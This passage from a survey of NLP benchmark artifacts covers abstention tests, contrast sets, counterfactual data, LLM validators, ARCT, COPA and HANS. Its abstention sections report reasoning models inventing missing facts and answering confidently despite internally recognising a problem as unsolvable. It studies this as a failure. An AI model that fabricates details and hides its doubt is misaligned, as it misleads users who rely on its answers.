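A second kind of added sentence, which repeats most of the question but inserts "not", suggests how these models decide when to abstain. For a question about which choice people typically leave independent, where the answer is "encoding", the added sentence states that they typically leave the "base64 choice" *not* independent. These additions left the answer in the passage but lowered the F1 of three models trained on SQuAD 2.0 by 57 to 61 points. Between 38% and 45% of all their answers changed from right to "unanswerable".

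Tran and colleagues suspect that the models find the sentence that shares the most words with the question and use that sentence alone to predict whether an answer exists. If so, training on SQuAD 2.0 changed the old shortcut without removing it, because the models still look for the best match but now abstain if it contradicts the question. Jia and Liang's sentences would rarely have revealed this behavior in models that always had to answer.

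### AbstentionBench

Every question in SQuAD 2.0 comes with a passage, but people also ask chatbots questions without one, and some of these lack a necessary detail, rest on a false premise or have no known answer. For example, nobody can work out a dog's dose from a prescription in milligrams per kilogram without knowing the dog's weight. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combined 20 datasets, including SQuAD 2.0, into a test with over 35,000 unanswerable questions and tested 20 language models on it.

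Some of the datasets are altered versions of maths and science tests. To make them, Kirichenko and colleagues copied problems that give information before the final question, then deleted everything except the question from each copy. Unlike the original, the copy should have no answer.

They used a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, to judge whether each response was an abstention, and it agreed with human labels 88% of the time. They count a response as an abstention if it expresses uncertainty or points out what is missing, even if it also gives a partial answer. They report two main measures:

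- *Recall* is the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains. Over-answering lowers it.
- *Precision* is the share of the model's abstentions that are on unanswerable questions. Over-abstaining lowers it.

Precision was generally high, so the models' main fault was answering questions they should have declined. Recall varied from almost 100% on one set of questions with unknown answers to almost zero on a medical dataset that leaves out details about the patient. Larger models did little better, and average recall was almost the same for the 8-billion and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1.

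Training for step-by-step reasoning made abstention 24% worse on average in two models tested by Kirichenko and colleagues. They compared DeepSeek R1 Distill and s1.1 with the ordinary chat models these were built from, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 32B respectively. Abstention also fell on maths and science problems, although s1.1 answered more of the answerable ones correctly. In some cases, the model made up the missing information and then solved the problem.

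The 24% comes from only two pairs of models, and the researchers checked the judge on responses from two other models that had no such training. Tülu 3, a series of models published at each stage of training, provides some independent support, since abstention fell after the stage that rewarded answers a program could check. If all the problems used in such training have an answer, the model loses nothing by always giving one, as with the original SQuAD. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest a similar explanation.

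Memorization may also contribute. The maths problems come from well-known tests, so a model that saw the originals in training might fill in the deleted information from memory. Its answer would be right for the original problem, but the scoring would still count it as a failure to abstain. Comparing the "made-up" details with the deleted ones would show how often this happens.

Letting s1.1 reason for longer raised its accuracy on answerable problems, but its abstention recall stayed flat or fell. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed. Instructions that described when to abstain raised recall for both ordinary and reasoning models without a significant loss of precision, so over-answering depends partly on what users or developers ask for.

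### Signs of missing information inside a model

The reasoning models often expressed doubt while working on a problem but then gave a definite answer. When Kirichenko and colleagues showed the judge the reasoning as well as the answer, it found more abstentions, but precision fell, especially for s1.1. The models were therefore also expressing doubt about questions they could answer, so doubt in the reasoning does not reliably indicate that information is missing.

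*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) looked for a more reliable sign in the models' internal activity. It tested five open reasoning models on SUM, a set of maths problems altered to make them unsolvable, for example by deleting a key fact or leaving an operation undefined. The prompt told the models to reply "I don't know" if a problem lacked information, but four of the five abstained on fewer than half of the unsolvable problems. In some failures the model made up a solution, and in others it kept reasoning until it reached the 10,000-token limit.

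The researchers then trained a *probe*, a simple linear classifier, to tell solvable from unsolvable problems using the model's internal activations as it reasoned. By the end of the reasoning, the probe was right more than 80% of the time for most of the models. When the researchers interrupted the reasoning and asked the model why the problem had no solution, it often gave the correct reason.

Liu and colleagues conclude that the models recognise unsolvable problems but fail to act on this. The interruptions are weak evidence for that claim, because the request reveals that the problem has no solution. The probe avoids this difficulty, but it was trained on original problems and altered versions, so it may have learned to detect traces of the alterations, just as a classifier can label SNLI's hypotheses without the premise. Testing it on naturally unsolvable problems would help to show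 whether it detects unsolvability or only these traces.

The signal was still useful. Liu and colleagues monitored the models' internal activity and, when it suggested that a problem was unsolvable, prompted the model to consider abstaining. The table gives results on SUM in percent.

| Model | Abstains if unsolvable, before | After | Correct if solvable, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.9 | 60.9 | 62.0 | 60.9 |
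| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21.1 | 73.9 | 69.7 | 67.3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37.0 | 74.3 | 70.4 | 68.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2 | 75.3 | 60.9 | 61.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 54.2 | 78.2 | 66.6 | 65.0 |

Abstention rose by 24 to 53 points, while accuracy on solvable problems changed by less than 3. The method thus made the models answer fewer unsolvable problems, with little sign that they abstained too often on solvable ones. Within each family, larger models abstained more often, unlike in AbstentionBench. This may be because finding a gap in a hard maths problem takes mathematical skill. All five models are small and date from 2025, and neither study covers the much stronger systems released since.

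## Contrast sets, small edits that change the right answer

Changing a word or two can make a question unanswerable, as in SQuAD 2.0, or change its answer. BoolQ, for example, pairs the question "Did Deion Sanders ever win a world series?" with a passage that mentions his part in the 1992 World Series, and the answer is no. Changing "win" to "play in" makes the answer yes. A model that relies on the question's topic, or on names that appear in both the question and the passage, will tend to give both versions the same answer and get one wrong.

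### Pivots, contrast sets and consistency

The original item is the *pivot*, and its edited versions form a *contrast set*. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, define these terms formally. For them, a *decision boundary* is the division of all possible inputs by their right answers, which they write as a set of pairs (*x*, *y*) of an input and its answer. The *local decision boundary* around a pivot *x* is the part of that set close to *x*,

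{(*x*′, *y*′) | *d*(*x*, *x*′) < ε},

where *d* is a measure of distance between inputs and ε is the largest distance that still counts as close. A contrast set *C*(*x*) is any sample from the local decision boundary, usually one in which *y*′ differs from the pivot's answer *y*. If ŷ(*x*′) is the model's answer to *x*′, the model is consistent on the set when

ŷ(*x*′) = *y*′ for every (*x*′, *y*′) in *C*(*x*).

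*Contrast consistency* is the share of contrast sets in which a model answers every edited example correctly. In their experiments, Gardner and colleagues also require the model to answer the original example, called the pivot, correctly.

Gardner and colleagues give no formula for *d* and leave it to experts to judge which edits are small. Ideally these experts are the dataset's makers, who know best which skills it should test. Gardner and colleagues advise them not to look at a model's answers while they edit. An editor who sees which versions fool a model may write more of that kind, and the test will then reflect that model's weaknesses, as happens with adversarial filtering. Editors can still try a few early edits on a model to decide which kinds are worth the time. Gardner and colleagues also doubt that a program could do the editing, because a program that reliably changes the right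 answer would usually need to be able to do the task already.

### Edits for three tasks

DROP is a reading test on passages about American football games, census results and wars. Its questions are meant to require counting, sorting and arithmetic, but they contain some easy patterns. The most frequent answer to "How many" questions is 2, and questions about which event came first usually follow the order of the passage. The experts made three kinds of edit:

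- They added steps of reasoning, which the football questions often had but the others did not.
- They reversed the meaning of part of the question, for example by changing "shortest" to "longest", or asked "Which countries" instead of "How many countries".
- They changed the order of events, by swapping them in the question, moving them in the passage or exchanging their dates.

In NLVR2, a model has to classify a sentence about two photographs as true or false. The experts could edit the sentence, for example by changing "twice the number of dogs" to "three times the number of dogs", or keep the sentence and replace one photograph with another that shows more dogs.

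The third task is parsing, in which a program links each word of a sentence to the word it depends on. Phrases that begin with a preposition are a classic difficulty. In "We ate spaghetti with forks", the phrase "with forks" belongs with "ate", but in "We ate spaghetti with meatballs", "with meatballs" belongs with "spaghetti". The experts searched existing collections for such sentences and changed only the words after the preposition. For example, they changed "The clerics demanded talks with local US commanders" to "The clerics demanded talks with great urgency", so that the phrase belongs with "demanded" instead of "talks". Half of the 150 edits moved the link from a noun to a verb in this way, and the other half moved it from a verb to a noun.

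### Results on ten datasets

For each dataset, Gardner and colleagues chose a model that performed at or near the best level of the time, trained it on the original training data, and scored it on both the original test examples and the edited ones. Most of the models build on BERT, RoBERTa or similar language models from 2018 and 2019.

| Dataset | Task | Contrast sets | Edited items | Original test | Edited items, score | Consistency |
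|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLVR2 | Is a sentence true of two photographs? | 479 | 994 | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
| IMDb | Is a film review positive? | 488 | 488 | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| MATRES | Which of two events came first? | 239 | 401 | 73.2 | 63.3 | 40.6 |
| UD English | Parsing of prepositional phrases | 150 | 150 | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |
| PERSPECTRUM | Is an argument for or against a claim? | 217 | 217 | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
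| DROP | Counting, sorting and arithmetic | 623 | 947 | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| Quoref | Questions that depend on what a pronoun refers to | 415 | 700 | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 |
| ROPES | Applying a cause and effect to a new situation | 974 | 974 | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 |
| BoolQ | Yes/no questions | 70 | 339 | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| MC-TACO | How long, when or how often things happen | 646 | 646 | 38.0 | 14.0 | 8.0 |

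(The scores are F1 for DROP and Quoref, exact matches for ROPES and MC-TACO, correct attachments for parsing, and accuracy for the rest.)

Every model did worse on the edited items, by 4.6 to 25.7 points. Consistency is even lower because a single error fails the whole set. It is also hard to compare across datasets, since larger sets give a model more chances to fail. BoolQ has nearly five edits per pivot. If the model's errors were unrelated, it would get only about 17% of the sets fully right. It got 59.0%, so its errors must have been concentrated in a minority of the sets.

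### What consistency reveals about the errors

Where each pivot has one edit, the two accuracies set limits on consistency. If a model gets a share *p* of the pivots right and a share *q* of the edits, its consistency *c* must satisfy

*p* + *q* − 1 ≤ *c* ≤ min(*p*, *q*).

It reaches the minimum if no pair contains two errors, and the maximum if the errors coincide as often as possible.

On IMDb, the limits are 78.0% and 84.2%, and unrelated errors would give 79.0%. The reported figure is 77.8%, so it seems that hardly any pair contained two errors. A model that overlooks the edits would produce this pattern, because reviews are either positive or negative and giving both versions the same label gets exactly one of them right. This is only weak evidence that the model overlooks the edits, though, because unrelated errors would have put two errors in just 1% of the pairs.

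The 77.8% is also slightly below the minimum, by more than rounding can explain, so the three IMDb figures can't all describe the same answers to the same 488 pairs. The original score may include other reviews, or the figures may come from different runs. On BoolQ, the original score can't cover only the 70 pivots, because no whole number of correct answers out of 70 rounds to 86.1%.

For parsing, Gardner and colleagues make clear that the original score is for the pivots, so we can calculate the number of pairs of each kind. The same calculation for PERSPECTRUM assumes that its original score covers only the pivots, an assumption that fits the printed percentages.

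| Outcome | Parsing | PERSPECTRUM |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 26 | 171 |
| Only the original right | 71 | 25 |
| Only the edit right | 43 | 15 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 6 |
| Both right, if errors were unrelated | 45 | 168 |

The parser got exactly one version right in 114 of 150 pairs. It got both right in fewer than 25% of pairs, the rate expected from choosing at random between the two plausible attachments. It had probably learned, for example, to attach "with" to "talks" after "demanded talks", whatever comes next. Gardner and colleagues give this explanation and add that the parser is "almost always unable to change its attachment", though judging by the counts, this happened in about three quarters of pairs. An ordinary test would be unlikely to reveal the problem, since any particular sequence like "demanded talks with" is rare. The same kind of parser gets 95.7% of all attachments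 right on the Penn Treebank. The errors on PERSPECTRUM show no sign that the model was ignoring the edits.

### Whether the edited items are harder

The edited items might simply be harder or have more wrong labels. To check this, Gardner and colleagues tested themselves on four of the datasets, using at least 100 original items from each dataset and one edited version of each item. Nobody answered items they had written.

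| Dataset | People, original | People, edited | People's drop | Model's drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 94.3 | 93.9 | 0.4 | 9.6 |
| PERSPECTRUM | 91.5 | 90.3 | 1.2 | 4.6 |
| Quoref | 95.2 | 88.4 | 6.8 | 15.1 |
| ROPES | 76.0 | 73.0 | 3.0 | 15.2 |

Extra difficulty in the edited examples can explain only a small part of the model's drop on IMDb and ROPES, but it might explain nearly half on Quoref. The samples are small, and the people tested were experts who knew the purpose of the edits.

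They did not run this check on DROP and MC-TACO, where the models' scores fell most. It would be particularly useful for DROP, because some edits add a step of reasoning, which could make a question harder for anyone. The model did best on those edits, however. On a sample of 100 edited questions, its F1 was 67.5 for added steps, 53.2 for reversed meanings and 47.3 for changes in the order of events. The low score on event order is consistent with a model that expects events to happen in the order the passage mentions them.

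Writing an edit usually took 1 to 3 minutes, or 17 to 50 hours for 1,000 edits. DROP took about a minute per edit, but the film reviews took about 7 minutes and parsing took 10 to 15. Parsing took longest because few sentences allow a suitable edit and the experts had to annotate each edited sentence again.

### Edits by crowdworkers

The 488 film reviews came from *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019). Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton had asked crowdworkers to reverse each review's verdict while keeping the text coherent and making no unnecessary changes. One worker turned a "thoroughly captivating" film into a "thoroughly mind numbing" one, and another raised a rating from 3 stars to 8. Workers spent about 5 minutes on each edit and earned $0.65 for it. Items edited this way, together with their originals, are called *counterfactually augmented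 data*.

The experts' edits seem harder for models than the workers' edits of the same reviews. When Kaushik and colleagues trained BERT on 19,000 original reviews, it scored 93.2% on the originals and 88.3% on the workers' versions, a drop of 4.9 points. Gardner and colleagues' similar model dropped 9.6 points on the experts' versions. The workers often inserted blunt words such as "great", "amazing" and "bad", which may have made their versions easier.

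Kaushik and colleagues also trained models on the edited reviews. The table gives accuracy in percent for BERT and a support vector machine (SVM), a simple classifier that here uses only word counts.

| Training reviews | SVM, originals | SVM, edited | BERT, originals | BERT, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 originals | 80.0 | 51.0 | 87.4 | 82.2 |
| 1,700 edited | 58.3 | 91.2 | 80.4 | 90.8 |
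| Both | 83.7 | 87.3 | 88.5 | 95.1 |
| 3,400 originals | 85.1 | 54.3 | 90.2 | 86.1 |

The SVM trained on the original reviews had learned to associate "horror" with bad reviews and "romantic" with good ones. Workers left such words in place when they reversed the verdict, so the words have the opposite association in the edited reviews and no longer predict the label in the combined data. The edited reviews alone also contain artifacts. An SVM trained on them did badly on the originals, much as the first SVM did on the edited reviews.

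For SNLI, the workers wrote a new version of each pair for each of the other two labels, changing either the premise or the hypothesis. Other workers then checked the new labels. A model that reads only the hypothesis cannot detect a changed premise. One such network, trained on all of SNLI, scored 69.0% on the original pairs and 15.4% on pairs with a new premise, below the majority baseline of 34.6%.

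The 15.4% follows almost exactly from the design. The network gives the same label to a hypothesis whatever the premise. If that label was right for the original pair, it is wrong for both edited versions. If it was wrong for the original, it is right for exactly one of the two. The expected accuracy is therefore

(100 − 69.0) / 2 = 15.5%.

BERT read both sentences, and its accuracy fell from 90.4% on the originals to 54.3% with new premises and 74.3% with new hypotheses. It was clearly using the premise, but not well enough to get many of the edited examples right.

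### Whether training on edits helps

If edits expose shortcuts in a test, adding them to the training data might stop a model from learning the shortcuts. Kaushik and colleagues tried this for sentiment, comparing models trained on 3,400 original film reviews with models trained on 1,700 originals and their edited versions. On Amazon reviews, Yelp reviews and tweets, the models trained with edits did better in 14 of 15 comparisons. BERT, for example, improved from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon and from 85.3% to 89.4% on Yelp.

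The results for inference were different. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, trained RoBERTa on 8,300 pairs from Kaushik and colleagues' dataset, 1,700 of them originals and the rest edits. On MultiNLI, this model did no better than RoBERTa trained on 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs. It did beat a model trained on the 1,700 originals alone, so the edits helped as extra data, but no more than the same number of new pairs did.

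This may be partly because edited items repeat most of their source text. The edited dataset contained 42,500 different four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in an ordinary sample of the same size. Huang and colleagues see no obvious value in paying for edits as training data if an edit takes as long to write as a new item.

*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) suggests a more specific reason. Suppose the hypothesis is "The two children near the lady are eating something", and a worker makes it false by changing "eating" to "drinking". A model can learn from this pair that the verb matters, but it may also learn to ignore everything that stayed the same, including the number of children. If it does, it will miss an edit that changes "two" to "three".

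To test this, Joshi and He sorted the edits by type and trained RoBERTa on one type at a time. Each training set had 700 originals and 700 edits, while the baseline was trained on 1,400 ordinary SNLI pairs. The table shows accuracy in percent on three kinds of edited test items.

| Training data | Inserted words | Replaced words | Changes in negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SNLI | 74.9 | 75.2 | 69.3 |
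| Inserted words | 79.3 | 67.8 | 55.0 |
| Replaced words | 68.6 | 79.7 | 66.0 |

Training on one type of edit improved performance on that type and reduced it on the others. Training on a broader category, the replacement of short phrases, transferred better to other types. When Joshi and He included more types of edit without enlarging the training set, accuracy on MultiNLI rose, which supports their view that too little variety had limited the benefit of edited data. On MultiNLI, the edited data beat ordinary SNLI data only when there were fewer than about 2,000 training examples. The benefit also depended on the model. BERT scored 60.2% with edits and 59.7% without, while RoBERTa, which was pretrained on more text, scored 70.0% with edits and 73.8% without.

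Edits can strengthen an existing artifact. Workers often made a hypothesis false by adding "no" or "not", so these words predicted contradiction even more strongly in the edited data than in SNLI. On MultiNLI pairs that contain a negation but are not contradictions, accuracy was 55.7% after training with edits and 63.3% after training on ordinary pairs. Huang and colleagues also found that training with edits made their model worse on test items with an added negation.

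The two tasks may differ because a film review expresses its verdict in many places. Reversing the verdict usually takes several changes, so a single edited review can cover many of the relevant words. An SNLI hypothesis is one short sentence, and a worker can often change its label by editing a single word.

### A contrast set scored by the model that wrote it

Moderation systems for hateful language often react to particular words, so they may also flag people who object to those words. Yadav and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?*, built a contrast set for this problem in Hinglish, a mixture of English and Hindi in Latin letters. In each pair, one sentence says a woman was called a certain slur, and the other says it is wrong to call a woman that. Only the first counts as misogynistic. A program generated the set's 416 items from 40 templates. They consist of 163 pairs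 and 90 unpaired harmless sentences. Slurs occur equally often under both labels, so a slur's presence doesn't predict the label.

Yadav and Bhardwaj tested five simple classifiers and kept each family of templates entirely in either the training or the test data. Two had the same accuracy, 76.7%, but one was consistent on 62.6% of the pairs and the other on 52.8%. On the 144 items that contain slurs, the best classifier had an accuracy of 92.8% and a consistency of 81.9%.

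Those last two figures cannot both describe the same set of answers. A consistency of 81.9% means that both answers were right in 59 of 72 pairs. Each of the other 13 pairs has at least one wrong answer, so accuracy can be at most 131 of 144 items, or 91.0%. The accuracy is probably an average over five test sets of unequal size.

They also report that an unnamed frontier language model, the same one that wrote the benchmark, got all 416 items right with the labels hidden. They describe this score as an optimistic ceiling because the model had already seen the design. But they also call it "independent label validation", and it can't be independent, because the model would probably apply the same criteria for misogyny when labelling the items as it did when writing the templates. Yadav and Bhardwaj supply a program for testing other language models but had not run it, and they say the labels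 still need a second human annotator. The perfect score is therefore weak evidence that frontier models can tell the use of a slur from a complaint about it.

### Language models as validators

Writing and checking edits by hand is slow, so researchers have tried to automate both. *AutoCAD* (2022) describes a way to generate counterfactual training items automatically. Language models can also check the edits, but in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, Tang and Qu (2026) found that this can bias a test in favour of the models it is meant to evaluate.

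Tang and Qu studied a related kind of test made up of *minimal pairs*. The two sentences in a pair differ in one respect, and only one is supposed to sound acceptable. A model gets the pair right if it assigns a higher probability to that sentence. Tang and Qu used 348 English pairs, each judged by about 20 people, and 1,693 Quebec French pairs, each judged by 12. They then had Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Luna judge the same pairs, either by choosing the better sentence or by rating each one separately.

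When they had to choose, the models agreed with the majority of human judges on about 94% to 95% of the English pairs, slightly more often than a panel of five people did. But most labels in the benchmark were right, so a validator can score well by accepting nearly every label, even though the purpose of validation is to find the wrong ones. The models caught only 9% to 20% of the pairs where at least half of the judges did not support the label, while a single human judge caught 47%. This comparison is uncertain because there were only 19 such pairs in English.

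The false alarms matter more for the scores. Tang and Qu tested ten open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on the pairs whose labels people supported. They had chosen Gemini's ratings as their main filter before testing these models. Accuracy was 18.9 points lower on the pairs Gemini flagged than on those it accepted (95% confidence interval 15.8 to 22.1). All ten models were less accurate on flagged pairs under each of the seven validation methods. In one French pair, 92% of the judges preferred the intended sentence, but all seven methods flagged the pair and only two of the ten models got it right.

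Removing every pair Gemini flagged raised the models' average accuracy by 5.6 points, while removing the same number of random pairs had no effect. A replication on Dutch pairs found a gap of 13.4 points and a gain of 1.6 points. The ranking of the ten models hardly changed, so the main harm is that they all look more capable than they are.

Some of the flagged pairs may be difficult for any reader. In the English and French data, pairs that a single human judge flagged were also harder for the models, by 13.7 points, but the gap was larger for each of the seven validators. The difference was less clear in Dutch. Tang and Qu suggest that validators and tested models share preferences because they learned from similar text. Their experiment doesn't test this explanation or show whether larger models would benefit in the same way.

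Phang and colleagues found that a model does worse on items selected because a closely related model found them hard. Validators create the opposite bias, in favor of related models, because they remove items those models get wrong. The same could happen with contrast sets, which Tang and Qu did not study. A validator that overlooks a small edit would mark the new label as wrong, and deleting the item would then remove one that exposes this mistake. Tang and Qu recommend sending flagged pairs to human judges instead of deleting them.

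## Balancing or reversing a known cue

Experts can write a contrast set without knowing which shortcut a model uses, but researchers who have already found a cue can test for it directly. In a *balanced* test, the cue occurs equally often with every answer, so a model that relies on it alone does no better than guessing. In a *reversed* test, the cue points to the wrong answer, so the same model does much worse than guessing. Reif and Schwartz selected such items from existing data, while the researchers below wrote new ones.

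A simple way to balance items with two answer options is *mirroring*. For every item, researchers write a second one with the same options but a different question, so that the other option is correct. A model that uses only the options must choose the same one both times, so it gets one of the two items right and scores 50%, whatever cues the options contain.

### Arguments with a negated claim

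In the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task (ARCT), a model receives a claim, a reason and two *warrants*, assumptions that could link the reason to the claim. The reason supports the claim when combined with the right warrant, but leads to the opposite claim when combined with the wrong one. In one item, the claim is "Google is not a harmful monopoly" and the reason is "People can choose not to use Google". The right warrant is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do.

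In *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, Niven and Kao (2019) trained BERT on this task 20 times. The best run scored 77.0%, close to the 79.8% average for people without training. This result surprised Niven and Kao because the items require knowledge about the world that the task doesn't supply.

They looked for words that occur in only one of an item's two warrants. A word's *coverage* ξ is the share of items in which this happens, and its *productivity* π is the share of those items in which the word is in the right warrant. A model that picks the warrant with the word, and guesses on all other items, has an expected accuracy of

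½ + ξ(π − ½).

The strongest single cue was "not". In the training data, its coverage was 0.66 and its productivity 0.65, so relying on it alone would give 60% accuracy. In the test data, the figures were 0.77 and 0.52, which would give only 51.5%, so "not" alone explains little of BERT's test score. Niven and Kao found weaker cues in many other words, such as "is", "do" and "are", and found that BERT depended on "not" less than simpler models did.

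They then hid parts of each item. Finally, they mirrored the test set by negating every claim, which makes the other warrant correct. The table gives BERT's accuracy in percent.

| What BERT saw | Original test, median run | Original test, best run | Mirrored test, median run | Mirrored test, best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim, reason and warrants | 71.2 | 77.0 | 50.5 | 53.3 |
| Reason and warrants | 57.4 | 75.0 | 50.0 | 50.2 |
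| Claim and warrants | 50.3 | 73.2 | 50.0 | 51.8 |
| Warrants only | 67.5 | 71.2 | 50.1 | 50.2 |

Niven and Kao argue from the best runs that cues explain the full model's entire 77% score. The warrants alone give 71%, adding the reason gains 4 points, and adding the claim gains 2. This sum is weak evidence because it matches the full model's score only in the best runs, and the full model may not have used a cue even if that cue could produce the score.

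The mirrored test is stronger evidence because a model that sees the whole item could have scored above 50%. A model that doesn't see the claim had to score about 50%, since only the claim differs between an item and its mirror image. If BERT kept its median accuracy of 71% on the original half of the test, it scored only about 30% on the mirrored half, so it was mostly choosing the same warrant after the claim was reversed rather than guessing.

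Niven and Kao conclude that BERT "has learned nothing about argument comprehension", but part of the drop may come from the mirrored items' unfamiliar form of argument. According to their paper, BERT trained on original items, in which the reason always favours the claim. In a mirrored item, the reason usually counts against the claim. For example, one item gives people's ability to choose not to use Google as a reason to call it a harmful monopoly. A model could understand the original form of argument and still fail on this one. The human scores are for the original items, so they don't show how much harder the mirrored ones are.

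### Balanced COPA

In the Choice of Plausible Alternatives (COPA), a model picks the more likely cause or effect of an event from two options. Kavumba and colleagues found that these options contain cues too (*When Choosing Plausible Alternatives, Clever Hans can be Clever*, 2019). In the 500 training items, the word "a" had a coverage of 0.212 and a productivity of 0.575, which gives an accuracy of 51.6% by the formula above. RoBERTa, trained on the options alone, combined many such cues and scored 59.6%.

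The researchers mirrored each training item by keeping both options and changing the event so that the other option became correct. They left the test set unchanged. In one original item, the event is "The woman hummed to herself", and the likely cause is that she was in a good mood, not that she was nervous. The mirrored item changes the event to "The woman trembled", which makes nervousness the likely cause. Crowdworkers answered 97% of a sample from the balanced set correctly, compared with 100% for the originals, though they agreed with each other less. In some new items, the answer depends on a detail, such as receiving "someone's package" instead of "a package".

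To see whether models still used the cues, Kavumba and colleagues split the test set into 190 Easy items, which the options-only RoBERTa got right in all three runs, and 310 Hard items. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Training data | BERT, easy | BERT, hard | RoBERTa, easy | RoBERTa, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 original items | 83.9 | 71.9 | 91.6 | 85.3 |
| Half of the balanced set (500 items) | 76.8 | 72.8 | 87.4 | 85.4 |
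| Full balanced set (1,000 items) | 74.7 | 74.4 | 88.9 | 89.0 |

Balancing removed BERT's 12-point advantage on Easy items, so BERT had been using the cues. It also removed RoBERTa's 6-point advantage, which suggests that RoBERTa used them too, but to a lesser extent. Kavumba and colleagues conclude instead that RoBERTa does not seem to rely on them.

They also take the better scores on Hard items as a sign that BERT partly learns the task once the cues stop working. With 500 training items, however, those scores rose by less than a point for both models, so most of the later gain probably comes from doubling the training data. Balancing stopped the models from using the cues but did not clearly make them better at the task.

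This result is milder than the one on ARCT. Kavumba and colleagues suggest that COPA is easier, since programs that only measure how strongly words are associated had reached 71.4%, and that BERT handles negation badly, which matters more in ARCT. The COPA experiment also balanced the training data, while the ARCT experiment balanced the test data. *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (2017) had already reported that adding reversed items to ARCT's training data left neural models no better than guessing, but those models were much simpler than BERT.

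Mirroring the options does not remove cues that link an option to the event. *Are Prompt-based Models Clueless?* (2022) reports that RoBERTa averaged 78% on COPA when the words of each option were shuffled. Some of that accuracy may reflect real knowledge, since a person can guess why someone hummed from "mood good a in was she".

Later models did much better on the original COPA. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* lists scores between 97.4% and 99.4% for the five best systems on a leaderboard in 2023, compared with 100% for people. A score of 97.4% on 500 items means 13 errors. Even if all 13 were on Hard items, the system would have answered 96% of those correctly, so cues in the options can explain little of its success. It could still have used other cues or been pretrained on the test items. ChatGPT, without training on the task, scored only 58.0% in a 2023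 test.

### HANS

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, studied a cue that depends on both sentences of an NLI pair. They suspected that models treat a hypothesis as entailed if all its words occur in the premise. This rule usually works in MultiNLI's training data, where they counted 2,158 pairs that support it and 261 that contradict it. In 133 of the contradicting pairs, the premise contains a negation and the hypothesis doesn't, so a model could learn a separate rule for those pairs and still keep the word-overlap rule.

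Their test, HANS, has 30,000 pairs, 1,000 from each of 30 sentence templates. Every hypothesis uses only words from its premise, and exactly half follow from the premise, so word overlap doesn't predict the label. The pairs target three versions of the rule, from broadest to narrowest. The table gives accuracy in percent for BERT trained on MultiNLI, averaged over the templates.

| Rule: a premise entails | Example where the rule fails | Accuracy, entailed | Accuracy, not entailed |
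|---|---|---|---|
| Any hypothesis made of its words | "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor" | 94.8 | 16.4 |
| Any unbroken sequence of its words | "The doctor near the actor danced" and "The actor danced" | 99.4 | 3.8 |
| Any complete clause or phrase in it | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" and "The artist slept" | 99.8 | 16.2 |

BERT scored about 84% on MultiNLI's own test set. On HANS, it labelled about 93% of the pairs as entailment. The separate scores show this pattern, but the overall average of 55% looks like guessing. When the two sentences differed only in who did what to whom, as in "The senators mentioned the artist" and "The artist mentioned the senators", BERT was wrong every time. Three older models did even worse on most pairs that were not entailed.

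The difficulty of the sentences does not explain these errors. Crowdworkers scored 76% on a sample, well below the 92% that others had measured on MultiNLI, but they did about equally well on entailed pairs (75%) and non-entailed pairs (77%). Three linguists averaged 97%.

McCoy and colleagues mainly blame the training data, because other tests had shown that BERT can distinguish a subject from an object. To test this, they added 30,000 new pairs built from the HANS templates to MultiNLI's 392,702, and BERT then did very well on HANS. It could have memorised the templates, so they also trained models with some templates left out. BERT learned to handle sentences that begin with adverbs such as "probably" without seeing that template. But when they left out passive sentences that entail the hypothesis and kept passive sentences that do not, its accuracy on the missing type was 0%, probably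 because it had replaced one shortcut with another. A high HANS score is therefore weak evidence of understanding if the model has trained on similar pairs.

RoBERTa, released later in 2019, did better without such training. In Reif and Schwartz's experiment, the large version, trained on all of MultiNLI, correctly classified just over half of the non-entailed pairs.

### A test for every word

These tests target cues that someone had already noticed. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, propose a standard that covers all single cues at once. They call a task a *competency problem* if no single feature, such as the presence of a word, makes any label more likely than another:

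*p*(label | feature) = 1 / (number of labels).

They argue that every language-understanding task should meet this standard. "Amazing" is more common in positive film reviews, but a competent reader would not judge a review by this word alone, because it also occurs in negated or sarcastic sentences. On this view, any correlation between a word and a label is an artifact, even if it exists in real reviews.

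They use a simple model to show how such artifacts arise. Suppose a writer draws reviews from an unbiased source, where half of the reviews with "amazing" are positive. When a review with "amazing" is negative, the writer rejects it with probability *r* and draws again. The writer thus keeps all of the positive half but only a share 1 − *r* of the negative half, so the share of positive reviews among those with the word becomes

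½ / [½ + ½(1 − *r*)] = 1 / (2 − *r*).

This is 0.5 if the writer rejects nothing and approaches 1 as *r* approaches 1. Rejecting one negative review in 13 raises it to 0.52.

To detect such a bias, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues compare the observed share *p̂* with the expected share *p*₀. If *n* items contain the word, chance alone gives *p̂* a standard deviation of √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)/*n*), so the deviation in these units is

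*z* = (*p̂* − *p*₀) / √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)/*n*).

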